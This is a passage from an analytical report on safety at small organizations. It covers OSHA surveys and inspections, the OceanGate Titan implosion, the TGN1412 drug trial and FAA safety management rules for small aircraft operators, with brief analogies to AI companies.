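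| OSHA inspection in the past five years | 3.41 (yes), 2.19 (no) | 0.27 | 6.5% |
| Injury rate in the sector | 3.05 (high), 2.37 (low) | 0.19 | 3.1% |
| Owner's view of the industry | 3.19 (relatively dangerous), 2.55 (average or safer) | 0.12 | 1.3% |

Firm size and inspection were the best predictors of how many activities a firm reported, ahead of how dangerous the sector was or how dangerous the owner thought it was. Firms that had been inspected reported about 1.2 more activities than firms that hadn't. The published figures imply a difference of about 0.8 after adjusting for the other factors. But the full model explained only 27% of the variation between firms, so most of it came from things the survey didn't measure.

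Part of the effect of size comes from the scoring. One of the six points was for having a safety committee, which would make no sense in a business of three people. Larger firms also have more chances to send someone on a course. Even so, larger firms did better on every activity, including those a tiny firm could easily do.

The inspection result is also questionable, because nearly 35% of the firms said that OSHA or a state equivalent had inspected them in the past five years, when OSHA's normal inspection rate would have produced less than 10%. Some owners may have been thinking of another official, such as a fire or health inspector. The SESAME researchers found the same confusion among European owners. If so, the survey may have measured the effect of inspections in general. Owners who took safety seriously may also have been more likely to remember a visit.

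Sims analyzed the earlier survey, from 1983, in RAND's *Hazard Abatement as a Function of Firm Size* and found instead that larger firms and firms that had been inspected did more about safety. According to Sinclair and Cunningham, though, both effects faded once the analysis accounted for managers' attitudes and internal arrangements such as a production foreman or designated safety staff. The best predictor was whether the manager regarded safety and health as a serious concern.

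The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Being larger makes a firm more likely to have a foreman and safety staff, so a model that adjusts for these will hide part of the effect of size. The 2002 survey asked owners only how dangerous their industry was. An owner can think bookselling is a safe trade and still care about a loose shelf, so the small coefficient of 0.12 is not evidence that the owner's attitude is unimportant.

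### A randomized test of inspections

Comparing inspected firms with uninspected ones can be misleading, because inspectors go to dangerous workplaces, often after an accident. A workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next year, whether or not an inspector visits.

California provided a way around this, because its safety regulator chose some of the workplaces it inspected in high-hazard industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, *Science*, 2012) compared 409 workplaces randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked.

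After the inspections, injury rates fell by 9.4% compared with the control group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. This looks like a real improvement in safety rather than a drop in the reporting of minor injuries, which should have reduced the number of injuries by more than their cost. The researchers found no sign that the inspections harmed employment, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival, though a study of this size could miss a small effect.

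This is the strongest evidence in this field because the inspectors visited workplaces chosen at random. It applies most directly to ordinary injuries in dangerous industries, where inspectors know what to look for and employers have rules to follow.

Mendeloff and Gray (2005) compared two explanations for how a single inspection reduces injuries. The inspector might find a particular hazard, such as an unguarded blade, and the employer might fix it, in which case only injuries linked to that hazard should fall. Or the visit might prompt the employer to pay more attention to safety in general, which would reduce other kinds of injury too. They found evidence for both, but the second effect was stronger.

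In their explanation, a firm deals with one problem at a time. Orders, wages and breakdowns come before safety until an inspector's visit makes safety the priority. This fits the SESAME reactors well. It also means that an inspection may do some good even if the inspector misses the worst hazard in the building.

The smallest firms get less of this benefit. OSHA exempts some low-hazard firms with fewer than 11 employees from routine inspections, though it still investigates complaints and accidents at these firms. In the 2002 survey, about 22% of firms with fewer than 10 employees reported an inspection in the past five years, compared with more than half of firms with more than 20.

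### Free advice without fines

An owner who suspects that the workshop breaks the rules has a good reason not to ask an inspector for help, so OSHA keeps its free consultation service separate from enforcement. According to RAND, OSHA developed the program for firms with fewer than 500 workers. Safety+Health's *Safe at any size* reports that the states provide the consultants and federal OSHA funds 90% of the program. A consultant visits at the employer's request, points out hazards and suggests ways to fix them. The consultant can't issue fines and doesn't pass the findings on to inspectors, as long as the employer corrects any serious hazards.

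This gives small firms access to expertise they couldn't justify employing full-time. Cameron Glass, an Oklahoma company that makes backboards for professional basketball, has 112 employees and a dedicated safety professional. A firm of thirty in the same business would struggle to justify the salary, but it could still have a specialist visit for a day or two.

The obvious weakness is that the employer has to ask for a visit. Learners will ask, and reactors might if somebody suggests it, but avoiders are unlikely to invite anyone from the government. Advice may also be less effective without the threat of a penalty. Sinclair and Cunningham cite earlier research that found smaller reductions in injuries after visits from organizations that couldn't issue fines.

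In the 1983 survey, by contrast, visits from workers' compensation insurers predicted safety activities better than OSHA inspections did. Insurers can't fine firms either, although they can affect what firms pay for cover. The survey looked at how many safety measures firms took, while the research on fines looked at injuries, so the two may both be right. Regardless, a voluntary service cannot replace inspection for the firms that most need it.

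### People owners trust, and tools that fit

Small employers may prefer to hear about safety from someone who isn't an official, but the evidence conflicts. *Small business owners' health and safety intentions*, an American survey, cites one study which found that regulators and insurers were important incentives for owners. It cites another which found that owners distrusted government agencies and consultants, and took advice on environmental improvements only from suppliers, customers and other owners.

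SESAME examined 44 programs from 12 countries that seemed to have helped small firms. The successful ones usually involved personal contact, often through a trade association, a union or another owner the firm already trusted. Programs that cost nothing reached more firms. Even avoiders sometimes became interested if the help was free, came at the right moment and promised to raise productivity. The researchers picked these programs because they looked like good practice, so the collection is weak evidence of how often similar programs fail.

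Tools also worked better when they were specific to a trade. A large company has safety staff who can turn a general rule about hazardous substances into instructions for its own paint shop. A garage with six mechanics has no such staff, so someone outside has to write the instructions in terms mechanics use. Writing them once for all garages takes far less work than having each garage write its own, and owners don't have to work out which parts of the law apply to them.

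Several countries have tried to make risk assessment easier. Italy introduced simplified forms for small firms without major hazards. Finland has a national workbook, and a Finnish official told Howard and colleagues that it had helped many workplaces. The share of Finnish workplaces that regularly assess their risks rose from 73% in 2014 to 86% in 2019. Estonian employers can complete an assessment online with guidance and phone the labor inspectorate if they get stuck.

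Estonia, Greece and Lithuania then had the most notable increases between 2019 and 2024. Lithuania had expected an electronic system to make assessments easier, but its share had also fallen from 76% to 59% in the previous five years, so some of the later rise may have been a recovery. These figures don't measure whether anybody used the assessments. A form that an owner can finish in half an hour could easily add to the unused paperwork that the SESAME researchers repeatedly found.

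Walters and colleagues concluded that tools and advisers depend on credible public inspection. Avoiders respond mainly to pressure from inspectors or large customers, and advisers persuade owners more easily when somebody enforces the rules they explain. In Sweden, for instance, new rules on stress at work attracted a lot of publicity, and people in small Swedish firms were much more likely than those in other countries to recognize stress as something an employer should assess and prevent.

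European governments have been moving away from this recommendation. EU-OSHA found that the share of EU workplaces visited by a labor inspector in the previous three years fell from 49% in 2014 to 40% in 2024, and that it fell for workplaces of every size.

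## OceanGate: a small company that overruled its own safety staff

OceanGate, a company in Everett, Washington, avoided inspectors while taking paying customers nearly four kilometers down to the wreck of the Titanic. On 18 June 2023, its submersible Titan imploded during a dive, killing all five people on board, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was OceanGate's co-founder and chief executive.

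Two American investigations explain how this happened. The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes in detail how Rush ran the company. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) focuses more on why the hull failed.

### Fewer engineers and higher prices

Rush and a partner founded OceanGate in 2009 and began with a secondhand steel submersible. By 2017 the company had about 20 engineers, many of them students or recent graduates, but that number fell to about 12 in 2019 and three in 2023. The OceanGate party on Titan's last voyage had 21 people, including contractors, volunteers and customers' relatives.

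OceanGate's money came from investors and customers. In 2017 it agreed to sell Titan's first hull to a company of investors for $5 million, with the last $1 million due only after a successful dive to 2,500 meters. It also announced that it had filled all 54 places on its 2018 Titanic expedition at $105,129 each. It didn't reach the wreck until 2021, and by 2022 a place cost $250,000.

OceanGate spent customers' payments as they came in, and its former finance director told the Coast Guard that it couldn't afford refunds. Each time it canceled an expedition, it still owed people dives but no longer had their money.

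### An uncertified hull

Submersibles that go below 1,000 meters normally have a spherical hull, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. A sphere usually holds three people at most. Rush wanted room for five, so OceanGate built a cylinder, and it used carbon fiber to make the vessel light and cheap to transport. On the last dive, the pilot and a Titanic expert took two seats, which left three for customers instead of the one that a three-person sphere would have left.

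Engineers calculated that an early design would survive to about 13,200 meters, but a one-third scale model imploded at about 4,200. That was barely deeper than the Titanic, which lies at about 3,800 meters.

Shipowners often hire a classification society, a nongovernmental body such as Lloyd's Register, to review a vessel's design, witness important tests and survey the vessel regularly. OceanGate originally planned to do this for Titan but dropped the plan in 2018. Rush told a critic that classification was "too expensive" and "not doable".

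In a blog post the next year, OceanGate argued that classification took years for new designs and did not ensure that crews followed good procedures. The point about procedures is true, but it is a reason to have good procedures as well as a certified hull. According to the NTSB, the nine other submersibles that could dive to 4,000 meters in 2023 all met either a classification society's rules or a military standard.

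### The first warnings

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, had more than 25 years of underwater experience and was responsible for the safety of crew and customers. In January 2018, he inspected the first Titan hull before the engineers handed it over to his department. His report listed 26 components that needed attention and described "very visible signs" of separated layers and porosity in pieces cut from the ends of the carbon-fiber cylinder.

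Lochridge wanted more tests of the hull before anyone dived in it. Rush argued with him for two hours the next day, recorded the conversation and fired him four days later. The dismissal letter said the two men were at an impasse over the hull.

Lochridge then complained to OSHA, which handles seafarers' retaliation claims. OceanGate sued him, alleging among other things that he had shared confidential information with OSHA. The OSHA investigator had a backlog and never started on the case, and his email to the Coast Guard didn't reach its recipient. After ten months, Lochridge withdrew the complaint because the legal battle had worn him and his wife down. The US Coast Guard calls this a missed opportunity for the government to intervene early.

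In March 2018, more than 20 submersible specialists signed a letter to Rush expressing "unanimous concern" about Titan. They warned that OceanGate's experimental approach could have consequences from minor to catastrophic. Their professional society never formally sent the letter, but Rush got a copy and called the person behind it. The signatories knew more about deep diving than almost anyone at OceanGate, but they could not make Rush test the hull.

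In April 2019, the owner of another submersible joined a deep test dive and heard noises like gunshots. He wrote to Rush that part of the hull seemed to be breaking down, and asked what would make Rush call off further dives. Rush replied that he planned up to five more dives, but named no result that would stop him.

OceanGate's first director of engineering also refused to approve that summer's Titanic expedition, and Rush had to schedule more test dives. In May, a pilot with a flashlight found a crack in the hull. OceanGate canceled the expedition, told customers about problems with the support ship but not about the crack, and fired the engineering director in July.

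The engineering director's refusal slowed Rush down, at least for a few weeks. But Rush could fire him and appoint a successor, so the refusal didn't protect anyone who dived in the next hull.

### A bang, and the wrong graph

Scale models for the second hull did even worse than the earlier model. The first of them imploded at 2,800 meters, and OceanGate stopped testing the next at 2,500 meters because it was about to fail. The company then switched to bonding together five separate layers, each about an inch thick, but never tested a scale model made this way. The full-size hull passed a pressure test to 4,200 meters in 2021, but OceanGate didn't test how many dives it could survive.

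Titan reached the wreck 13 times in 2021 and 2022. If every dive carried the same risk, 13 successes couldn't rule out a risk as high as 21% per dive at the usual 95% confidence level. They are even weaker evidence of safety for a hull that may degrade with use.

OceanGate relied on sensors inside the hull to warn of damage. Some detected the sound of tiny cracks, and others measured how much the hull deformed under pressure (strain). A display turned yellow after about 30 cracking sounds and red after 50. Rush set these thresholds and rejected an audible alarm. OceanGate had based the warnings on its earlier hull and models, so nobody knew what sounds the new hull would make before it failed.

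On 15 July 2022, as Titan came up from the wreck on dive 80, people inside it and on a nearby boat heard a loud bang. Customers and staff were told that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. Rush looked at the sensor data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." Titan made three more dives that month, two of them to the wreck.

OceanGate plotted strain against time, beside a plot of depth. This makes dives hard to compare, because a submersible reaches each depth at different times on different dives. After the accident, the NTSB plotted strain against depth instead. Pressure rises with depth and a sound hull deforms in proportion, so the graph should be a straight line. The line was straight until dive 81, when some gauges began to show a curve near the surface.

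The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated and that OceanGate should have taken Titan out of service immediately. Redrawing the graph from data already on the company's computers would have taken almost no effort, but someone had to know which graph to draw, and Rush had to accept the result.

### The last season

Titan's hull survived two more dives to the wreck after its layers separated, so the separation alone did not destroy it. The NTSB thinks something else damaged the hull later, but couldn't establish what. OceanGate left Titan uncovered in a Newfoundland parking lot for part of the winter, where water in the hull could have frozen and expanded. In 2023 it towed Titan behind the support ship for a total of about 2,900 nautical miles, instead of carrying it on deck as in previous years. OceanGate never studied how the winter storage or the towing would affect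 the hull.

OceanGate's last director of engineering left in February 2023, and the company began that year's season without a replacement. The first four missions took no one deeper than about 10 meters. The fifth carried three customers and included the season's first deep dive, but the NTSB concluded that by then the hull was too weak to survive a trip to the wreck. The US Coast Guard found that senior leaders let financial shortfalls and customers' expectations take priority over the authority of the mission director, the employee in charge of each dive.

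### Who could have stopped the dive?

OceanGate had many safety procedures. Its manual required monthly safety meetings, and several people had safety duties, at least on paper. Titan had a checklist of 105 items before each dive and 29 afterwards, but none of them was an inspection of the hull or its monitoring system.

| Safeguard | Who was responsible | Why it failed to stop Titan |
|---|---|---|
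| Safety program | A director of safety | No former employee interviewed could name this person |
| Duty to cancel unsafe dives | The mission director | The pilot had the final say on the submersible's own safety |
| Engineering approval | The director of engineering | The post was vacant, and Rush had made the decisions even when it was filled |
| Hull monitoring | The pilot | There was no written rule for aborting a dive |
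| Risk score for each dive | Rush, the mission director and possibly the pilot | Investigators found no score that counted as too high |
| Corporate oversight | Six board members | Rush controlled what they heard |

The mission director came closest to having the authority to stop a dive. Under the manual, the mission director had to cancel a dive after three major problems or whenever conditions were unsafe, and the pilot had to follow the mission director's instructions except on matters of submersible safety. This exception is sensible when the pilot is an ordinary employee, because it lets the pilot refuse to dive in a faulty vessel. But it also meant that when Rush, the chief executive, was the pilot, the mission director could not overrule him about the hull.

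Suppose the mission director had wanted to cancel dive 88 because of the bang the year before. A graph would have shown the evidence, but nobody had drawn one, and the company had no engineering director to ask for it. Rush could have overruled the decision and fired the mission director afterwards, as he had fired others. The board was ashore, and no outside inspector was involved.

The board was a weak check. One member, a retired Coast Guard admiral, told investigators that he had no expertise in vessel regulation and that Rush rarely sought the board's advice. He couldn't remember any member objecting at a meeting, and he still regarded Rush as a hero. Another member had designed the hardware for the hull monitoring system, so he was not an independent judge of it.

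Employees on OceanGate's last expedition told the NTSB that safety was a priority and that the company encouraged them to speak up. They considered the small boats that carried people to and from Titan the biggest hazard. But Lochridge and others said that managers ignored concerns about the design. Both accounts may well be accurate, since questioning the hull threatened the expedition in a way that making the boat rides safer didn't.

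### Size, choice and weak regulation

OceanGate's small size made it easier for Rush to hold so much power. He was one of only two trained pilots, so the person who most needed the revenue could also judge whether the hull was safe. Directors were easy to replace, and when one left, the company had no large department of specialists to repeat their objections.

Rush overruled both Lochridge and the first engineering director when OceanGate had between about 12 and 20 engineers. A larger team would not have helped much while he made the final decisions. Independent oversight would not have required many people. If Rush had agreed, OceanGate could have given two outside directors direct access to the engineers and the power to ground Titan. An AI company would have the same weakness if its founder decided which test results the board saw, however distinguished its directors were.

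OceanGate's first submersible, Antipodes, is good evidence that a small company could get certification. A classification society certified it throughout the time OceanGate owned it. Antipodes had a conventional steel hull, which is much easier to approve than a new carbon-fiber one. But classification societies have a process for new technology, which OceanGate chose not to complete.

The company also chose to mislead its customers. The waiver they signed in 2023 said the submersible had made fewer than 90 dives, but that figure included dives in the scrapped first hull. The hull they were about to use had made only 35. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Coast Guard would have recommended a criminal referral if Rush had survived.

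Weak regulation made these choices possible. Since 1993, US law has required the Coast Guard to inspect small submersibles that carry even one paying passenger. OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists", gave them jobs such as cleaning, and never registered Titan or arranged an inspection. A technician who objected to this testified that Rush said he would "buy himself a congressman" if the Coast Guard became a problem.

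The Coast Guard had no specific standards for building submersibles, only voluntary guidance that it hadn't updated since the law changed, and it didn't monitor dives at the wreck. VOCM's *TSB says Lack of Oversight Led to Titan Tragedy* (2026) reports that Canada's Transportation Safety Board also blamed a lack of oversight. The BBC's *Titan implosion that killed all five on board was 'preventable', says report* notes that Jason Neubauer, who chaired the Coast Guard inquiry, called for stronger oversight and "clear options" for operators with new concepts. Both would help a small company with an unusual design.

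Large organizations overrule their engineers too. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger in unusually cold weather. Their managers reversed the advice after NASA challenged it, and seven astronauts died. But NASA did at least ask the contractor for written approval before the launch, whereas by June 2023 OceanGate had no director of engineering whose approval Rush could have asked for.

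## TeGenero: a small drug company whose trial was run by a contractor

Unlike OceanGate, TeGenero asked for approval before it put anyone at risk. In December 2005, the German drug company applied to the MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, to test an antibody called TGN1412 in people for the first time. The MHRA and a London ethics committee approved the trial. On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers received the drug, and within 16 hours all of them were in intensive care.

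TeGenero was a spin-off from the University of Würzburg with a handful of staff, so it paid other organizations to do much of the work. Boehringer Ingelheim made the drug, an antibody, and an outside laboratory did the main safety tests on monkeys. Parexel, a contractor that runs trials for drug companies, gave the drug to the volunteers in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital in London. TeGenero was still the trial's sponsor, which means it was responsible for the trial.

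Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) took over the men's care that night and described what happened in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Two of the eight volunteers got salt water instead of the drug. Of the six who got TGN1412, five had a severe headache within 90 minutes and all six had back pain within 95. They became feverish, and after about four hours their blood pressure fell. Then their lungs and kidneys began to fail. All six survived, but two needed intensive support for 8 and 16 days, and one man lost fingers and toes.

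### Why the monkey tests misled TeGenero

A T cell, a type of white blood cell, normally needs two signals to multiply. One comes through the receptor that recognizes the cell's target, and the other through a receptor called CD28. TGN1412 attached to CD28 in an unusual place and activated the cell without the first signal. TeGenero hoped the drug would mainly multiply regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system, and so treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis.

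Most T cells carry CD28, however, so it wasn't obvious why the drug should favor the regulatory ones. The evidence that it did came from rodents. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) suggests that the failure to investigate this surprising result properly may be the root cause of the disaster. In the volunteers, the drug set off a cytokine storm, an excessive release of the chemical messengers that cause inflammation. The median level of one of them rose from about 3 to 1,760 picograms per milliliter in an hour.

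Monkeys had tolerated weekly doses of up to 50 mg per kilogram for four weeks. They looked like a good substitute for people because the antibody attached to their CD28 about as well as to the human version, but an antibody can attach equally well to the cells of two species and still affect them differently. A likely explanation, given in *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model*, is that macaques' memory T cells (long-lived cells left over from earlier infections) lose their CD28, while human ones keep it.

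Tests on human blood cells had missed the danger too. *TGN1412 10 years on*, an account by NIBSC, the UK's official laboratory for biological medicines, explains that the cells didn't react when scientists simply added the drug to them. After the accident, the laboratory's staff used a hair dryer to dry the drug onto a plastic plate and tested the cells again. The cells reacted more strongly than they did to the most potent stimulant in the laboratory. Monkey cells still didn't react that way.

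There had been one faint warning. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that some cytokine levels had risen moderately in treated animals, but none became ill.

### Two ways to choose the first dose

TeGenero based its starting dose on the highest dose that had not harmed the monkeys, 50 mg/kg. Larger bodies usually need less of a drug per kilogram, so the equivalent human dose was 16 mg/kg. The usual practice was to divide this by at least 10, which would have given 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero appeared very cautious because it divided by 160, giving a starting dose of 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of what the monkeys had tolerated.

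The other method starts from the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans, called the minimum anticipated biological effect level. Sims calculates this dose for TGN1412 in two ways in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*. The first uses a 2003 laboratory study in which 0.1 micrograms per milliliter of the mouse antibody that TGN1412 came from made human T cells multiply. It would take about 0.25 mg to reach that concentration in a man's 2.5 liters of blood plasma.

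The second estimates what share of the CD28 receptors the drug would fill. The share is roughly C / (C + K), where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration that fills half the receptors. For TGN1412, K was 1.88 nanomolar. TeGenero's dose gave a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar just after the infusion, so it would have filled 18.7 / (18.7 + 1.88), or about 91%. That may be reasonable for a drug that blocks a receptor, but Sims suggests starting below 10% for one that activates it.

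| Basis for the first dose | Dose per kg | Dose for a 70 kg man | Receptors filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest dose harmless to monkeys | 0.1 mg | 7 mg | about 91% |
| Lowest effective concentration in human cells | about 0.003 mg | 0.25 mg | about 26% |
| Filling no more than 10% of receptors | 0.001 mg | 0.07 mg | about 9% |

*The last column uses the simple formula above.*

Sims recommends the lowest of these figures, which is a hundredth of the dose the volunteers received. The trial was supposed to start with a small dose and increase it, but a dose ten times higher would only have raised the share of filled receptors from 91% to 99%. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later measured the share in the laboratory as 45–80% at TeGenero's dose, which is still far above 10%.

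A lower starting dose makes a trial longer. TeGenero planned to enroll 32 volunteers in four groups of eight. Starting at 0.001 mg/kg and roughly tripling the dose each time would have added four groups before the trial reached 0.1 mg/kg, doubling its size. A lower starting dose also doesn't remove the danger, since the doctors eventually have to reach doses that have an effect, but it gives them a chance to see a mild reaction first. A Russian company later gave the same antibody to volunteers, starting at about a thousandth of the London dose, and none of them had a cytokine storm.

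### Ten minutes between volunteers

Parexel gave the first infusion at 8:00 a.m. and then treated another volunteer every ten minutes. The sixth man to get the drug received it at 9:00. Since the earliest severe headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, stopping at the first complaint could have spared two men at most. Attarwala writes that the first volunteer already had symptoms when the last one got the drug. The published timings make this possible but don't confirm it.

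If Parexel had waited two hours after dosing the first man, it would have seen that something was wrong before treating anyone else, and the trial would have injured one person instead of six. If the first man had received the salt-water placebo, the wait would have revealed nothing about the drug. But only one of the first four volunteers could get the placebo, so Parexel would have seen the reaction in the second man at the latest. Even waiting a full day between volunteers would have added only a week for each group of eight, or about four weeks to the whole trial.

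According to the volunteers' information sheet, the infusions would be staggered "for practical reasons". The plan included safety monitoring, and TeGenero promised in its application to pay close attention to cytokine levels. But an outside laboratory analyzed the blood samples eight hours after the infusions, so the results could not have protected anyone in the group.

Waiting works only when the harm appears quickly. Attarwala also describes a trial of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, by the US National Institutes of Health, a large organization. A pilot study treated 43 patients for two or four weeks without apparent liver damage. In the next trial, a patient fell ill in the 13th week. The researchers took every patient off the drug, but seven more developed severe liver damage, and five people died in all. An AI developer can similarly give a model to a few users first, unless it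 publishes the weights.

### What the investigators found

The MHRA found that the antibody was not contaminated and that Parexel had followed the approved plan in giving it. According to BioWorld, it also found several lapses at Parexel. One volunteer's medical record was incomplete, a doctor lacked suitable training and experience, and nobody had checked TeGenero's insurance policy. Parexel had also let the two men on the placebo leave before confirming that they had not received the drug. The inspectors thought none of these lapses was likely to have contributed to the reactions. An MHRA spokesperson told The Pharma Letter (*UK TGN1412 report blames unexpected biological effect*) that inspectors often found three or four such lapses in a trial.

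The MHRA had approved the trial, so it was partly judging its own work. The health secretary therefore appointed a separate Expert Scientific Group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006) reports that the group made 22 recommendations, mostly about how to judge the danger of a new drug and how to give it to people cautiously. The group wanted sponsors to consider the lowest expected biological effect when choosing a dose, share more safety information, and treat volunteers one at a time with a suitable wait between them.

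More complete records at Parexel would not have changed the dose or the ten-minute interval. The main failure was that TeGenero and the people who checked its plan didn't understand how uncertain the drug's effects were.

Some warning signs were available, though. In November 2005, the Academy of Medical Sciences had pointed out that many antibodies are so specific to humans that they do little in the animals used for safety tests. Doctors also knew that some other antibodies could cause cytokine storms. The ethics committee received a letter on TeGenero's notepaper saying that the risk of a cytokine reaction was "considered to be low, although it cannot be completely excluded". The MHRA called the reaction "unpredicted", and Pharmafile's *Learning from Northwick Park* points out that this is different from unpredictable. I think the exact reaction would have been hard to foresee in 2006,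 but TeGenero could still have treated one volunteer and waited before treating the next.

The outside reviewers missed this too. The MHRA's medical assessor did not question the interval or the plan for handling a cytokine reaction. The ethics committee asked about the volunteers' pay, screening for tuberculosis and the wording of the information sheet. It also asked for an immunologist's opinion and received three responses, but only one, a letter on TeGenero's notepaper, directly addressed the trial's design.

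TeGenero's small size may have mattered. The Royal Statistical Society notes that major drug companies robustly question the decision to start human trials, and a company with more immunologists might have had someone who doubted the monkey results or the interval. But Parexel was a large company, one of its statisticians helped write and review the plan, and the regulator had far more staff than TeGenero, yet they all let the plan through. I therefore see this as weaker evidence against small companies than the OceanGate case, where people inside the company had spotted the danger.

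### New rules for first trials

In 2007, the European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first trials in humans. For high-risk drugs, the agency told sponsors to calculate the starting dose both from the lowest dose expected to have a biological effect and from animal safety tests, and normally to use the lower result. It also advised treating one volunteer first. The agency revised the guideline in 2017, after a volunteer died in a trial in Rennes, France. Staff had given five other men another dose the morning after he went to hospital. In the revision, the agency covers repeated doses in more detail and asks sponsors to decide in advance which results will stop a trial.

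The MHRA had already begun in May 2006 to send applications for the riskiest first trials to the government's independent advisers on medicines. It encouraged sponsors to consult these experts before applying. Such advice probably helps a small company more, because a large one is likely to have its own immunologists.

### When the company runs out of money

TeGenero filed for insolvency in July 2006 because it couldn't attract investors after the trial. The Associated Press reported that the company said the filing would not affect the men's claims, which its insurers were handling. A lawyer for the two most seriously injured men complained in Irwin Mitchell's *Not Surprised says lawyer for the Northwick Park Trial victims following insolvency* that the company had filed before anyone had considered their claims. Parexel denied responsibility and pointed to the MHRA's finding that Parexel's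 lapses had not contributed to the injuries.

The men could therefore expect little from TeGenero beyond what its insurance paid. Every policy has exclusions and a maximum payment, and an insolvent sponsor usually can't make up the difference. Parexel had not checked TeGenero's policy before the trial, although the volunteers might have to depend on it for years of medical costs and lost earnings.

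Limited assets can also weaken a company's reasons to be careful. Suppose a company worth £10 million runs a trial with a 1% chance of causing £100 million of harm. Removing that risk is worth £1 million to everyone affected, but only £100,000 to the owners, who can't lose more than the company. If the safeguard costs £300,000, owners who care only about money will skip it. This incentive matters more for expensive safeguards, and it probably doesn't explain TeGenero's choices, since a longer wait between volunteers would have cost very little and the accident destroyed the company.

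Insurance can correct some of this if the insurer understands the danger and either charges for it or refuses cover until the company fixes it. But insurers' prices don't always follow the danger closely. *A python's embrace* (Winters, 2026) examines a COVID-19 trial of chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, old drugs with a strong safety record. Supplementary policies for the trial cost more than £110,000 and delayed approval by up to nine months in some countries.

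Contractors still make Parexel's mistake. The MHRA's *Insurance review in Phase 1 clinical trials* (2025) describes inspections in which contractors had assumed that the ethics committee had judged whether the sponsor's insurance policy was suitable, but the committee checks only that the policy exists. Private trial units should check the policy for exclusions themselves, and do so again whenever it renews.

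### What a sponsor can't hand over

ICH E6(R3), the international standard for good clinical practice that regulators finalized in 2025, lets a sponsor transfer any of its trial tasks to a contractor. The sponsor keeps ultimate responsibility for those tasks, including protecting volunteers, and must oversee the important ones. This also applies when the contractor passes work to another company.

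Without this rule, a sponsor could escape blame by hiring a contractor, and the contractor could say it had only followed the sponsor's plan. But the rule doesn't ensure that a small sponsor has the knowledge to oversee the work or the money to compensate injured volunteers. TeGenero could hire Parexel to run a ward and take blood samples, but it still needed someone who could ask why the next volunteer was getting the drug before anyone knew how the first had reacted. An AI company that buys safety tests from outside, as Thinking Machines Lab does, needs someone with similar judgment.

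Small drug companies can get discounts on regulators' fees, but the discounts don't relax the safety requirements for giving a new drug to volunteers. The European Medicines Agency charges companies less for scientific advice if they have fewer than 250 staff and limited revenue or assets. In the United States, a company with fewer than 500 employees can avoid the fee of more than $4 million for its first application to sell a drug.

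## Safety management rules for small aircraft operators

Small aircraft operators in the United States will soon have the same basic safety duties as airlines, but can carry them out in simpler ways. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted its rule on safety management systems, known as Part 5, for airlines only in 2015. In April 2024, it extended the rule to charter and commuter flights, air ambulances, air tours and some aircraft manufacturers.

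The FAA's final rule, *Safety Management Systems* (2024), covers about 1,848 charter and commuter operators and 715 air-tour companies. Of the charter and commuter operators, 59% have fewer than ten employees and only six have 1,000 or more.

Existing operators have until May 28, 2027 to set up a safety management system and send the FAA a declaration of compliance. The agency had proposed two years but allowed three after operators objected. FAA's *Safety Management System (SMS)* (2026), a web page dated June 2026, still gives that deadline for existing operators and for charter companies that were on the FAA's list of applicants before January 21, 2025. Most newer companies need a system before they can start flying. The FAA doesn't approve a small operator's system in advance, but its inspectors check it during routine surveillance.

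Many operators have been slow to comply. Just under half of the 77 respondents to a helicopter trade association's survey said they already complied, while about a quarter had barely begun or not started (Hill, 2026, *VAI survey*). Most operators had not yet said they would comply, according to Business Jet Traveler's *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* (2026).

### The four parts at two sizes

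A safety management system is a written set of roles and procedures for finding, controlling and reviewing hazards. The current regulation, eCFR's *Part 5—Safety Management Systems*, divides it into four parts.

The safety policy sets objectives, promises resources, requires employees to report hazards and defines which behavior leads to discipline. It must also include a code of ethics that makes safety the company's highest priority. An "accountable executive" signs the policy. This person has final authority over the flights and controls the company's money and staff.

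Safety risk management requires a company to look for hazards whenever it introduces or changes a system or procedure. The company must then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and choose a way to control the risk. Before putting the control in place, it must judge whether the remaining risk would be acceptable.

Safety assurance means using audits, incident investigations and a confidential employee reporting system to check that the controls work. Safety promotion covers training and communication, such as explaining to staff why a procedure has changed.

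| Part | An airline might | An operator with ten staff might |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Make managers in each department responsible for safety | Post one page, signed by the owner, in the office |
| Risk management | Keep a database of hazards and send serious ones up through several levels of managers | Fill in a worksheet or write the analysis in a notebook |
| Assurance | Combine hundreds of pilots' reports to spot trends, and run formal audits | Watch the work, fix problems and note the results |
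| Promotion | Run courses and send out regular bulletins | Hand each pilot a memo before the flight |

*Illustrative arrangements. Part 5 doesn't prescribe either set.*

The FAA gives the example of a tour company with two helicopters and four pilots. One pilot reports a new, unmarked power line across a canyon on the tour route. The company calls the power company and learns that the line is half an inch thick and that nobody knows when the markers will arrive. Hitting the line would be catastrophic and the route goes right past it, so the company decides the risk is unacceptable and changes the route. It then checks that pilots are following the new route and gives each of them a memo about the hazard, and all the records fit in a notebook.

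This is an easy case because the pilot could see the power line and avoid it with almost no effort or expense. A small AI team could also keep its records in a notebook, but it would need much more expertise to work out what its model might do than the pilot needed to notice the line.

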